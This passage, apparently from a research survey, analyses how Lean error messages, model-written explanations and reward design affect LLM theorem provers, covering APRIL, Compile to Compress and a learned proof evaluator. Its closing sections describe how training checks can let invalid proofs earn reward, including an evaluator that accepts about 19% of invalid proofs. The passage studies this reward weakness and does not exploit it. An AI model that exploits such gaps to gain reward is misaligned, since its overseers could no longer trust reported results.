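On PutnamBench, the original prover solves 14 more problems when it can repair its proofs, without any new training. Training on the supervised examples adds one more, and expert iteration on the prover's own repairs adds another 16. So a large part of the difference between 63 and 28 comes from how the provers used their attempts. Lin and colleagues had already trained the original prover to correct proofs, so it was not new to error messages when it solved 46 problems with repair. On ProofNet, training on repairs lowers the final score, and on miniF2F none of these changes makes much difference.

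Extra computation probably doesn't explain the advantage of repair. With 256 attempts per problem on PutnamBench, the original prover solved 41 problems and Goedel-Expert solved 104. The original prover read about 54 million tokens and wrote 925 million, while Goedel-Expert read 510 million and wrote 476 million. The totals are nearly equal, and writing a token usually takes longer than reading one.

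Unlike the comparison by First and colleagues, none of these comparisons includes a prover that repairs proofs without error messages. So part of the gain could come from having a draft to improve, or from the reasoning that accompanied the repairs in the training data.

#### When a repair is worth an attempt

*Compile to Compress* also works out when repair should beat fresh sampling. Suppose a fresh proof succeeds with probability p and a repair with probability q, and every attempt is independent. Then n fresh proofs solve the problem with probability

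1 − (1 − p)^n,

and a search with h fresh proofs and n − h repairs solves it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^h × (1 − q)^(n − h).

Suppose each fresh proof succeeds with probability p and each repair with probability q. For the same number of attempts, replacing some fresh proofs with repairs makes a search more likely to succeed exactly when q is greater than p. For example, if p is 1%, at least one of 64 fresh proofs succeeds about 47% of the time. If q is 2%, at least one of five fresh proofs and 59 repairs succeeds about 71% of the time. An error message that raises the success rate of each repair by one percentage point could therefore make a long search much more likely to succeed.

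On easier problems, q may well be smaller than p. The paper tested this by making Goedel-Expert either write only fresh proofs or repair one proof repeatedly. Of 26 miniF2F problems that the original prover had needed between 5 and 64 attempts to solve, fresh proofs solved 20 and repeated repair solved 16. Of the 38 that the original prover had not solved in 64 attempts, fresh proofs solved 4 and repeated repair solved 5. For Kimina-Expert, the hardest group had 55 problems, of which fresh proofs solved 6 and repeated repair solved 11.

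The way the hardest groups were chosen favours repair, because they contain only problems that fresh sampling had already failed to solve. A difference of one problem out of 38 is also very weak evidence.

### Moving the message

In one experiment, *Compile to Compress* kept the wording of the messages and changed where they appeared. Each message was placed directly below the line that caused it, or all the messages were placed together after the proof. The paper fine-tuned Kimina-Prover-Preview-7B separately for each format, using the same procedure, and tested both versions on 477 miniF2F problems. For each problem, the model could write one fresh proof and make one repair.

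| Method | Problems solved after one pass through the training data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages at the end | 272 | 246 |
| Messages below the faulty lines | 279 | 284 |

For comparison, two fresh proofs from the original prover solved 277.

The difference after the second pass is 38 problems, although both models had the same English sentences in their input. Putting a message in the right place seems to matter a lot, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' calculation that most of the benefit of feedback came from the position of the first error. The paper does not make clear whether the messages at the end kept their line numbers. If they did, the model had to match numbers to lines, which can be difficult for language models; otherwise, it had to work out the position from the message and the proof.

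The model with messages at the end also did worse than two fresh proofs, and a second pass through the training data made it worse still. The counts combine the first proof with the repair, so they don't show which of the two got worse. The model with messages in place beat two fresh proofs by only seven problems. This difference is smaller than the gap between the formats, but it is a better measure of what repair added for this model.

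### Replacing or filtering the text

Changing the form of the feedback usually also changes its content. *ShannonProver* (2026), a system for cryptographic proofs, compares two agents. One receives the checker's resulting goal or error message after each tactic, and the other receives the output of a *proof-state compiler*, a program between the agent and the checker. The second agent made mistakes about as often as the first but used much less of its budget recovering from them.

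The figures cover only lemmas that both agents proved, so they reflect the resources each agent used more than its ability to find proofs. They suggest that raw messages are not the best form of feedback for a model. But according to the paper, the agent with raw output had to find the right move by trial and error, so the other agent probably had more useful information as well as a different format.

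*OProver* (2026) gives its model Lean's plain text instead of reducing each message to a category, because names, types and goals are often what a revision depends on. In the paper's example of a failed `linarith` call, the printed hypotheses are x ≤ y and y ≤ 0. Both hold when x = y = 0, so `linarith` has no contradiction to find. A reader of the full message can see that no other arithmetic tactic will work either and that the proof needs another fact or a different plan.

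This is an argument for keeping the printed terms, whether or not a developer has replaced the message's English wording with a code.

### Agents that receive everything at once

General-purpose models now do much of the work of repairing Lean proofs without being specially trained for it. They are useful for ablations in principle, because developers can change the prompt without creating the mismatch between training and testing that affects Goedel-Prover-V2. But the published experiments add or remove several kinds of information at once.

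Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built an agent one component at a time and tested it on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems, using Claude Opus 4.5. They began with independent attempts, then let the model revise its last attempt, with the full reasoning, code and feedback from that attempt in the prompt. Adding revision gave the largest improvement of any component, and longer memory gave the second largest. Tools for searching Lean's library and the web gave a smaller gain.

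The revision step introduces the failed proof and the error message together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the message. When a proof compiles but contains `sorry`, the feedback also includes the printed goal at each gap, which lets the agent develop a proof in stages. A further experiment could keep the previous attempt in the prompt and remove only Lean's output.

Their memory experiments compare two ways of keeping track of earlier attempts. In one, the prompt contained the last five attempts with their feedback. In the other, the agent kept short notes and updated them after each failure. With notes, it proved 7% more theorems on average, at 20% lower cost. This suggests that a model doesn't need the original wording of most old messages if it has recorded what it learned from them. But notes can also preserve a lesson for more than five attempts, so the benefit may come from that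 longer memory.

The value of feedback also depends heavily on the model. The Claude and Gemini models that Requena and colleagues tested solved similar shares of problems in independent attempts, about 5% at pass@20. Inside the full agent, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. Bad imports, often of files from older versions of Lean's library or files that never existed, caused 56% of the errors for Gemini 3 Flash and 33% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The Gemini models made these mistakes even though the prompt stated the correct versions and they had search tools. A clear message is apparently not enough if the model keeps relying on what it memorized in training.

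When the agent had memory and tools, name errors fell by 53% and syntax errors by 26%. Requena and colleagues think this left the agent more attempts to work on the mathematics.

#### The failed proof matters too

Liu, Yu and He (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, took ten failed proofs of a single theorem and tried to repair each one five times, with up to 32 revisions per run. Some usually led to a correct proof within a few revisions, but two rarely led to one. Across their experiments of this kind, results varied more between starting proofs than between repeated runs from the same proof.

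This is a problem for the formula above, which assumes that all failed proofs are equally repairable. It also affects ablations, because if two versions of a prover write their own first attempts, one may do better just because its failed proofs happened to be easier to repair. An experiment that compares error messages should therefore give both versions the same failed proofs.

Their complete system places each error message beside the tactic that caused it. On seven Lean projects, its pass rate was 12.8 percentage points above the average of its two base models at 32 attempts each, and it used 21.9% fewer model calls. But it also combines two models and uses a language model to decide whether each revision is an improvement. An alternative agent with the same models and Lean feedback, but more freedom to choose its next action, did worse on every project, so the feedback cannot explain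 that difference.

#### Repair and runtime

Deng and colleagues always include the message in their tactic-level repairs, so their experiment also compares repair as a whole with more sampling. It is useful mainly because they measured time. When the prover tried only one tactic at each step, adding one repair raised the share of solved theorems from 7.1% to 9.0%, while the average time per theorem rose only from 29.7 to 30.3 seconds.

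With larger budgets, it is doubtful that repair is more useful than sampling more tactics. Five tactics per step with one repair each solved 33.5% of theorems in 191.6 seconds on average, while eight tactics without repair solved 34.8% in 200.5 seconds. Sampling more tactics thus did slightly better at roughly equal runtime, although repair always helped when the number of sampled tactics stayed the same.

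Even the gain with one tactic may not come entirely from the error message. The repair model has four billion parameters, far more than the model that proposes the tactics, and might have solved some of the extra theorems from the goal state alone. Testing this would require little new code because the repair prompt has a separate place for Lean's message. However, the repair model was trained with that place filled, so leaving it empty would create the same difficulty as with Goedel-Prover-V2.

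### Repairs that need no reader

Some repairs don't require a language model. PALM (Lu, Delaware and Zhang), a system for the proof assistant Coq, has a language model write a complete proof and then corrects low-level errors with symbolic rules, according to Deng and colleagues. APOLLO (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh), which works with Lean, breaks a failed proof into smaller lemmas and uses auxiliary solvers and language models on the parts that failed.

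A rule for repairing proofs can work with only the category and position of an error, and a numerical code would identify the category as well as an English sentence does. For example, if Lean reports that a tactic had no goals left to solve, a program can delete the tactic at that position and check the proof again. If the deletion was a mistake, Lean will reject the new proof, so the rule doesn't have to be reliable.

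Other rules use the goal but not the wording of the error message. One module in Liu and colleagues' system tries a small set of automatic tactics and Lean's built-in lemma search on a failed step. When this succeeds, the system needs no further call to a language model. Lin and colleagues' goal-based repair doesn't need the wording either, although a language model still has to prove the extracted goal.

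Rules become less useful when the correct change depends on the proof's strategy. If the message includes the name of an unknown identifier, a program can search the library for similar names and try each one. But this fails if the model invented a plausible lemma that has no counterpart in the library. In OProver's `linarith` example, a rule that substitutes stronger tactics would fail with every one of them, because the hypotheses are consistent.

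Rule-based repair shows that some of the useful information in error messages doesn't depend on English, but it doesn't show how much. Deng and colleagues point out that APOLLO and PALM combine repair with so many other components that its contribution is hard to isolate.

### Provers before general language models

Earlier neural provers provide another kind of evidence, because many of them did not use pretrained language models. First and colleagues survey this work, including graph neural networks, which process a formula as a network of linked symbols, and other architectures that predict the next tactic from the current goal. TacticZero, a prover for the proof assistant HOL4, learned both how to choose tactics and how to search through reinforcement learning, and improved on the best previous results on a HOL4 benchmark.

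The proof assistant in these systems still either applied each proposed tactic and returned the new goals, or rejected the tactic so that the search could abandon that path. According to First and colleagues, existing proof generation methods had no way to use the error messages. The search therefore used only the fact that a tactic had failed, not the text of the message.

The older results show that a prover can learn from a proof assistant without reading English sentences, but they can't show how much English would have helped, because the systems used different proof assistants and benchmarks. First and colleagues note that Diva proved 33.8% of its Coq benchmark, while Baldur proved 47.9% of its Isabelle theorems. They warn that the difference could reflect the available training data or the difficulty of the theorems. Baldur's model was also far larger than those in most earlier provers.

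Some older provers did have access to words that people chose. A Coq prover called Passport, for example, used information from identifiers.

### What a test of the wording would need

None of these experiments separates the English wording from the formal content. First and colleagues remove the wording together with the position. Lin and colleagues remove it from a prover that had trained with it, and the agents receive it along with a failed proof. *Compile to Compress* comes closest to varying one part alone, but its two message formats differ mainly in the position. No experiment here replaces Lean's or Isabelle's sentences with codes, paraphrases or translations.

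A benchmark like miniF2F would be too small for such a test. Suppose two provers attempt the same theorems, one with the original wording and one with codes. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ in their success rates at the usual 5% significance level, the number of theorems required is roughly

n = d × (2.8 / δ)²,

where d is the share of theorems that exactly one of the two provers solves. In Baldur, repair with the whole message was worth 1.5 percentage points over fresh sampling at 16 attempts. If the wording accounts for half of that, δ is 0.0075. If d is 5%, the test needs about 7,000 theorems. The test half of miniF2F has 244, while First and colleagues' test set, with 6,336, is nearly large enough.

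Counting individual repairs would give more data. In the run described earlier, Deng and colleagues' repair model received nearly 90,000 rejected tactics. If two versions of the model received the same rejected tactics, and exactly one succeeded on 5% of them, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 0.2 percentage points. (Failures from the same theorem tend to be alike, so the real precision would be lower.)

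Both versions would have to train on their own form of the messages, to avoid the mismatch in Lin and colleagues' experiment. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, the source of Deng and colleagues' repair model, already provides suitable data. Each of its dataset's roughly 260,000 examples pairs a failed proof with Lean's messages, the proof state and a corrected version that compiles. A program could replace the fixed English in those messages with codes, and a second copy of the model could train on the result.

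## Explanations of errors written by other language models

Replacing Lean's fixed wording with codes would still leave a lot of English in that dataset, because each example also contains an explanation of the error and a suggested fix, both written by the general-purpose language model DeepSeek-V3-0324. Unlike Lean, which repeats a small stock of sentences, DeepSeek composed new text for each failed proof and could draw on anything it had learned in pretraining. If outside knowledge enters a prover's training along with error feedback, text like this is a more obvious source than Lean's messages.

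### How APRIL breaks proofs and explains them

The dataset's name, APRIL, stands for Automated Proof Repair in Lean. Its developers at the University of Washington describe how they built it in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*. Large collections of human errors are scarce, so the developers took 39,492 correct proofs from three public collections and changed them in four ways. Whenever Lean 4.22.0-rc4 rejected a changed version, they kept it, with the original proof as the repair. This gave them 260,125 broken proofs.

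| Mutation | Broken proofs | Change to the correct proof | What DeepSeek saw of the original when explaining the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 154,870 | A program replaces one theorem's name with that of a related theorem | The intended theorem |
| Tactic | 62,150 | A program replaces one to three tactics with similar ones, such as `nlinarith` with `linarith` | The intended lines |
| Multi-line | 24,786 | DeepSeek rewrites the end of the proof, up to half of it | Unclear, since the paper prints no separate prompt |
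| Line | 18,319 | DeepSeek fills in one deleted line | Nothing, according to the printed prompt |

The errors in the line and multi-line mutations are a language model's real mistakes, because DeepSeek generated them in code that was meant to be correct. The other mutations are mechanical substitutions.

The prompts in the paper's appendix show that DeepSeek often had the answer when it wrote an explanation. For theorem mutations, the prompt includes a "cheatsheet" that identifies the correct theorem and the wrong one, and the suggested fix has to begin by telling the reader to replace one with the other. For tactic mutations, the prompt warns that Lean may have reported only the first failure and asks DeepSeek to cover all the incorrect tactics. These two kinds make up 83% of the dataset. (For line mutations, the prompt restricts DeepSeek to the failed proof, the goal and the error. The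 paper's main text describes the explaining model as also seeing the original proof, which doesn't match.)

Suppose a proof uses the theorem `le_of_lt` to derive a ≤ b from a hypothesis h that a < b. A program replaces `le_of_lt` with `le_of_eq`, which needs a = b instead. Lean reports that h has type a < b where it expected a = b. This message doesn't contain the name `le_of_lt`, but DeepSeek's fix would, because the name was in its prompt.

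The earlier limit on what a message can contain, I(m; W | c) ≤ I(E; W | c), therefore doesn't apply to the explanation. Let x be the explanation, a the part of the correct proof that DeepSeek saw, and D DeepSeek's weights. Apart from random choices in sampling, x depends only on c, E, a and D, so the limit becomes

I(x; W | c) ≤ I(E, a, D; W | c).

The answer a mostly adds facts about Lean's library. D affects the limit more, since DeepSeek's weights contain a great deal of information about people and the physical world. But very little of that information is likely to appear in an explanation, because the prompts specify one to three sentences about why a proof fails and one about how to fix it.

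### Repair with and without explanations

The developers fine-tuned three models on APRIL. The input contains the failed proof, the goal state, the line with the error and Lean's message. The model has to write the explanation, the fix and the corrected proof, in that order. Unlike in Baldur, the explanations are part of the target, so training directly raises the probability of each word in them.

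For the test, each model had one attempt at each of 1,835 broken proofs, which came from 200 theorems outside the training set.

| Model | Before this training | Trained on explanations and repairs | Trained on repairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 27.4% | 31.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 15.5% | 34.6% | 36.7% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 11.1% | 31.9% | 36.9% |

The much larger Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, without this training, repaired 26.8%.

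All three models did better without the explanations. Goedel's gap is only about 39 proofs and could be chance, since many of the test proofs are variants of the same theorem. Kimina's gap of five points is less likely to be chance. One possible cause is the order of the output. A model that has just written that the proof needs a certain theorem will probably use that theorem, even if it is the wrong one.

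So Qwen's improvement from 1.1% didn't depend on DeepSeek's English explanations. It is less clear how much it depended on Lean's error messages, because *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* reports no run that leaves them out of the input.

The scores for each mutation also raise doubts about what the models learned. With explanations, Goedel's 8B model improved from 12.7% to 36.8% on theorem mutations and from 19.6% to 41.7% on tactic mutations. It hardly changed on line mutations, which are DeepSeek's own mistakes, moving from 19.4% to 20.8% for several lines and from 20.0% to 18.5% for one line. (These figures come from the paper's table of results, which disagrees in places with its text.) Part of the improvement may be knowledge of how the developers made the errors, because a model can learn to reverse a mechanical substitution. If `linarith` fails in this dataset,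 there is a good chance that the original proof had `nlinarith`. A Goedel model trained only on line mutations did somewhat better on them, at 21.5% with explanations and 25.5% without.

The developers had also tried giving real failed proofs from a small Kimina prover to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, but it usually rewrote them from scratch, which left no correction to learn from.

#### Explanations as advice to DeepSeek

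The developers argue that the explanations are useful in their own right. They gave DeepSeek failed proofs with explanations from Qwen. DeepSeek repaired 4% of the proofs when the explanations came from the original Qwen model and 29% when they came from the trained one.

The paper gives no figure for DeepSeek working without an explanation, but reports that DeepSeek and the trained Qwen did better together than either did alone. The original Qwen's explanations might have misled DeepSeek, which would exaggerate the difference. The trained Qwen had also learned from fixes that name the right theorem or tactic, so its explanations may often have contained the repair. It repaired 27.4% of the proofs on its own, close to DeepSeek's 29%, so DeepSeek may mostly have been carrying out Qwen's suggestions.

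*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* also says that Goedel and Kimina have become so specialised that they have lost much of their ability to write meaningful natural language, including explanations of their own work. The paper presents this as an observation and doesn't measure it. If this is right, training on Lean's error messages did not preserve the English that Goedel-Prover-V2 had from its base model.

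### Claude's account of repairs that never took place

*Compile to Compress* also used a general model to teach provers to repair proofs. For each training problem, the researchers sampled several proofs from the prover and selected one that failed and one that passed. They gave both to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Lean's messages inserted in the failed proof, and asked for reasoning that leads from the failed proof to the correct one. Claude's instructions included "Do NOT mention the correct solution in your output." The researchers then trained the prover to write Claude's reasoning followed by the correct proof.

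Claude explained the passing proof as a correction of the failed one, although the prover had produced it as a separate attempt. The researchers inspected 200 of these examples for each prover and judged that the correct proof built on the failed one in 198 cases for Kimina and 190 for Goedel. This probably means that a prover's attempts at the same problem tend to be similar.

Claude also had the working proof, so its reasoning could introduce the right idea even when nothing in the failed proof or the messages suggested it. A prover that imitates such reasoning has to guess the idea or draw on what it has already learned. APRIL's suggested fixes cause the same problem when they name a theorem that isn't in the input.

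The paper calls its method "hallucination-free" because Lean validated every corrected proof. The term is accurate for the code, but Lean did not check Claude's reasoning.

Claude's text made up a fairly small part of the training data. It accompanied about 3,100 repairs for Kimina and 4,500 for Goedel. The next stage, expert iteration, added 6,600 and 6,700 repairs that the provers had made themselves.

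#### What the ablation compares

In an appendix, *Compile to Compress* tests whether the gains came from Claude's abilities. The researchers gave Kimina-Prover-Preview-7B two attempts at each of 477 miniF2F problems and varied only how the model made the second attempt.

| Second attempt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A fresh proof | 277 |
| A repair with Claude's help, by the original prover | 280 |
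| A repair by the prover after supervised training on repairs | 284 |

The paper concludes that learning to repair matters more than access to a stronger model. However, the differences are small, and the prover with the best result was trained on Claude's reasoning. The experiment therefore compares Claude's help during the test with Claude's help during training. To find out what the reasoning contributed, the researchers would have to train a prover on the same pairs of proofs without it, which is how APRIL's developers tested their explanations.

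The results for Goedel are stronger evidence that Claude's text contributed little directly. The supervised stage, which included this text, made almost no difference on PutnamBench, and nearly all the gain from training came from expert iteration. But expert iteration started from the model trained on Claude's text, so it could have reinforced patterns the model had learned from that text.

### A right proof after a wrong diagnosis

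One of the paper's examples shows how loosely a prover's reasoning can be connected to the proof that follows. In the failed proof that 12 divides 4^(n+1) + 20, described earlier, the induction starts at 4⁰, so its base case is false.

Kimina-Expert's reasoning lists "two main issues", although Lean returned three errors. It notes that the goal in the zero case is `False` and that this makes no sense. It then checks 4¹ instead of 4⁰, finds that the remainder is right, and tentatively blames the simplifier for either finishing too early or not applying correctly. The simplifier had worked properly, and the model never finds the fault in the induction. It then tries a different structure, and Lean accepts the new proof.

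*Compile to Compress* turns a successful repair like this one into a training example. If the example keeps the original reasoning, the next version of the prover learns the mistaken diagnosis along with the valid proof.

### SITA's store of past errors

A developer can also supply explanations at test time, without changing the model's weights. *SITA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that applies general theorems about optimisation, already formalised in Lean, to particular problems. For example, it might apply a theorem about the convergence of gradient descent to logistic regression, a common statistical model. The system's language models, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1, have to write definitions and theorem statements as well as proofs.

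When the system resolves an error, it saves Lean's message with the faulty and corrected code. A language model compares the two versions and explains, in up to 200 words, what caused the error and why the change works. When a new error occurs, the system retrieves the three most similar entries and adds them to the prompt. The store holds 75 errors, including 21 syntax errors and 19 type mismatches.

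One entry concerns the Huber loss, a function that statisticians use to reduce the influence of outliers. The faulty code omits the argument δ, which Lean reports it can't synthesize. The stored explanation calls δ a "threshold" and the function's other argument a "residual". Neither word appears in Lean's message or in the faulty line. Both are standard terms in statistics, and the model may well have supplied them from pretraining. The explanation therefore draws on mathematical knowledge from outside Lean's message.

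Li and colleagues also tested the system without the retrieved advice. On 42 problems, the share of files whose definitions and statements all compiled fell from 57.1% to 45.8%, or by about five files. The share of proofs completed fell much less, from 51.2% to 49.8%. The model had Lean's messages in both conditions, so the test measures what the store of advice adds to them. But the store's entries can include examples of corrected code and references to theorems, so the English explanations may not account for all the difference. In one failed case, the model couldn't resolve a type mismatch even though the store already covered it.

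### What checking the proof can filter out

In APRIL and in the examples with Claude's reasoning, the correct proof existed before the explaining model wrote anything. Lean's check of that proof therefore did not depend on the explanation and could not detect a false one.

Expert iteration provides some protection, because the prover writes its reasoning first and the proof afterwards. Let q(t) be the probability that Lean accepts a proof written after the reasoning t. If the researchers keep only accepted proofs, the share of examples with reasoning t becomes

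P(t | accepted) = P(t) q(t) / Σ P(t′) q(t′),

where the sum covers all the possible reasoning t′. Suppose that half of a prover's diagnoses are right and lead to an accepted proof 30% of the time, while the other half are wrong and do so 10% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Then 75% of the examples kept will have a right diagnosis.

A remark that doesn't affect the proof leaves q(t) unchanged, so it is as common after the check as before. Lean ignores comments, so this applies to the comment about people holding their breath in a DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proof. The check therefore makes text that leads to bad proofs less common, but it doesn't remove facts about people or the world.

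Lean's check is even weaker when a model also writes the theorem statement, as in SITA, because Lean can accept a file that formalises the wrong problem. For this reason, Li and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, score the files as part of the evaluation.

I think explanations written by general models bring in outside knowledge more directly than Lean's messages do, although the knowledge they have been shown to carry is mostly about Lean and mathematics. They add little English to what existing provers learned in pretraining, but they would matter much more for the confined agent that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. If DeepSeek kept to the lengths set in its prompts, APRIL's training set contains between about 500,000 and a million sentences written by DeepSeek, whereas Lean's messages mostly repeat a few fixed sentences.

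APRIL's results suggest that such an agent would repair at least as many proofs if its developers left the explanations out. The effect is less clear for provers that reason at length before writing a proof, because *Compile to Compress* includes no experiment with a prover trained on the same repairs without Claude's reasoning.

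## Whether text reaches the reward itself

An explanation or error message in a prover's input affects training only if it changes the proofs the prover writes. Text that helped set the reward would have a more direct effect, because the reward determines which proofs become more likely.

In the earlier notation, c is the attempted proof, E the formal environment and m = F(c, E) the message. A reward can depend on these in three ways:

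- *Verdict only:* a program turns pass or fail into a number and discards the message.
- *Verdict and message:* a fixed program also uses part of the message, such as the position of the error. Since m depends only on c and E, so does the reward, apart from the effect of time limits.
- *A model's judgement:* a language model with weights θ reads the proof, or text about it, and judges whether the proof is valid. The reward then depends on θ too, and θ reflects what the model learned in pretraining.

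A reward can therefore use Lean's text and still be formal, as long as no trained model interprets it.

### Pass or fail, with terms for plans, length and format

The reward for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 depends only on the proof assistant's verdict. Xin and colleagues consider this exact check a significant advantage over the trained reward models usually used in reinforcement learning for language models. But most attempts at a hard theorem score 0, so they trained on theorems the model could already prove some of the time.

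Early in training, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 adds a penalty for proofs that leave out planned intermediate claims. Ren and colleagues introduced it because the finished proofs often departed from the plan in the model's own reasoning, and they report that enforcing the plan improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps. They don't say how large the penalty is or how they compare the plan with the proof. A program could look for the same formal statements in both, but if a language model made the comparison, its judgement would be part of the reward.

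Goedel-Prover-V2 adds a length penalty to the reward. In reinforcement learning an answer can have up to 24,000 tokens, and Lin and colleagues penalise answers that run into the last 4,000. They take the rule from DAPO, a training algorithm in which the penalty rises steadily from 0 at the start of this zone to 1 at the limit. An accepted proof with a 22,000-token answer would then get a reward of 0.5, and one that used all 24,000 tokens would get 0, the same as a short failed answer. The penalty discourages long analyses of error messages, whether or not they are correct.

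Leanabell-Prover-V2 calls Lean in the middle of its reasoning. When a proof fails, the error message is added to the model's output, and the model continues from there. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in the introduction to *Leanabell-Prover-V2* that feedback such as type errors and tactic failures is translated into reward signals. But their final reward has only two parts, one for whether the proof compiles, with a value such as 1.0, and a smaller one for correct formatting, such as 0.2. They also tried a structured reward based on the detailed feedback but did not get good results.

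Ji and colleagues exclude Lean's messages from the training loss as well. Otherwise, the model would also be trained to write them, because they appear in the same sequence as its reasoning.

None of these four rewards, as their developers describe them, depends on the wording of an error message.

### Credit for the steps before an error

Ji and colleagues left open whether a more elaborate reward could work. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, report some success with one that uses the position of the first error. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic scores 1. If not, the tactics before the first error get a fixed score, d₁, and the failing tactic and everything after it get another, d₂. Every token has the usual training weight for the proof as a whole, and they add each tactic's score, minus the share of attempts that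 passed, to the weight of its first token.

The scoring uses the position of the error from Lean's log but not the wording of the message, so it can score a proof that fails on its last line differently from one that fails on its first.

The miniF2F proof with 3 / 2 / 3 shows a weakness of this scheme. The mistake is in the first line, which would get d₁, and only the rewrite, where Lean reports the error, would get d₂. Kim and Yun argue that a tactic without an error is locally sound. That is true here, since Lean proved the auxiliary fact, but the fact was useless for the rest of the proof.

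After training with this reward, the prover STP-Lean's score on miniF2F rose from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem, while its score on ProofNet hardly changed (19.1% before and 19.0% after). These figures compare the prover before and after training, so they include whatever training on outcomes alone (pass or fail) would have achieved. Kim and Yun say their reward also beat outcome-only training in most settings.

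### How training code decides that a proof has passed

Even a reward based only on the verdict can depend on the text of Lean's messages. Training code often sends a file to Lean, searches the returned log for errors, and applies its own rules before recording a pass. A faulty proof can then earn a reward if Lean or the surrounding software fails to report the error.

The rules that Milikic and colleagues used to label proofs show some of what such code has to cover. The rules reject `sorry`, new axioms and altered theorem statements, as described earlier, and also forbid several other keywords, including `admit` and `unsafe`. The keyword search ignores comments and quoted strings, so a proof isn't rejected for containing the word "sorry" in a comment. The file must also import exactly the libraries that the benchmark specifies.

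These rules allow `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result without further checking, and commands that define new syntax or tactics. Milikic and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on the same trust assumptions as these features. An accepted proof may therefore rely on more than Lean's kernel.

The time limit also affects the reward. Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds per proof during training, while Milikic and colleagues normally allowed 60. When Milikic and colleagues cut the limit to 13 seconds, their prover scored lower. They also subtracted small amounts from the reward for timeouts (0.02), malformed output (0.1) and answers that didn't end properly (0.15).

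### A model that predicts Lean's response

In experiments by Milikic and colleagues at EPFL, each training step produced 1,024 proofs. Lean took about 420 seconds to check them with 64 parallel workers, 40% of the step's total time. The researchers therefore trained models to predict the results of Lean's checks.

The training data consist of 4.84 million Lean programs, 44.8% of them valid. Some came from public collections, including the APRIL dataset of broken proofs. To get more failures, Milikic and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on valid proofs and had it make further attempts at the same theorems. Lean 4.15.0 checked every program and supplied the goal states and errors.

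Their evaluator has two stages:

1. An 8-billion-parameter classifier reads the program and outputs "true" or "false". The evaluator rejects the proof if the probability of "true" is below one half.
2. A 4-billion-parameter model reads each remaining program and writes a copy of it, with predicted goal states and error messages inserted as comments. A simple program derives the verdict from this copy.

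The second stage counts a proof as invalid if the copy contains a line marked as an error, ends with a goal state and no further code, or reaches the length limit. Otherwise the proof counts as valid. The program checks for the error label but does not use the message after it, so the reward would be the same if the model predicted a type mismatch where Lean would report an unknown name.

Writing out the feedback still seems to improve the judgement. Milikic and colleagues tested the models on 68,932 programs by three public provers. The 4B model alone judged 85.1% of them correctly, whereas the larger classifier judged 75.2% correctly, or 83.1% with a better threshold. Together, the two stages reached 87.8%. They judged about 3.5 proofs per second on one GPU, four times as many as the 64 Lean workers.

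The predicted text is much more accurate for valid proofs. The exact-match scores given earlier, 0.969 for valid proofs and 0.623 for invalid ones, are averages over programs of

F1 = 2 × (matching comments) / (Lean's comments + the model's comments).

A comment matches only if its text is identical apart from spacing. In a sample of 1,002 invalid proofs, the 4B model accepted 260 because it predicted no error.

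One of these failures concerns the group theory theorem that x and g⁻¹xg have the same order. The attempted proof applies a lemma called `orderOf_conj`. Lean reports an unknown identifier, but the model predicts no error and continues to the end of the proof. The name follows the conventions of Lean's library and describes the theorem well, which may be why the model missed the error.

### About 19% of invalid proofs get through

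For a reward, accepting an invalid proof is a serious kind of error, because training then reinforces the mistake. Milikic and colleagues don't state this rate for the two-stage evaluator on the benchmark, but other figures determine it. The evaluator is right about 87.8% of all programs, 40.8% of the programs are valid, and it accepts 97.4% of the valid ones. If s is the share of invalid programs that it rejects, then

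0.878 = 0.408 × 0.974 + 0.592 × s.

This gives s = 0.812, so the evaluator accepts about 19% of the invalid programs. About 22% of the programs it accepts are invalid.

### Training with the mixed reward

During training, the evaluator runs alongside Lean and finishes a batch after about 90 seconds, when about 57% of Lean's verdicts are still missing. The software then cancels Lean's unfinished checks. It uses the evaluator's predictions in place of the missing verdicts, except where a proof has already failed one of the fixed rules. A training step takes about 720 seconds instead of 1,050, which is 31% less.

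Milikic and colleagues trained the same 8B prover with different rewards for one pass through about 21,800 problems. Lean checked all the final proofs, so a prover could not raise its test score with invalid proofs.

| Reward during training | miniF2F pass@1 | miniF2F pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean and two-stage evaluator | 62.2% | 72.4% |
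| The same, second training run | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Two-stage evaluator without Lean | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Lean and 8B classifier alone | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Lean and ModernBERT, a small classifier | 48.4% | 63.1% |

The mixed reward worked about as well as Lean's verdicts and better than Lean with the shorter limit, which takes the same time per step. More surprisingly, pass@1 rose by more than five points in the run without Lean, where the correctness reward came entirely from models' predictions. The result was close to that of Lean with a 13-second limit.

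The evaluator can sometimes be more accurate than a check with a time limit. It accepted 371 of the 463 valid proofs that had timed out. But timeouts made up only 3.5% of the attempts in that sample, so the evaluator is mainly useful for saving time.

#### What one epoch can show

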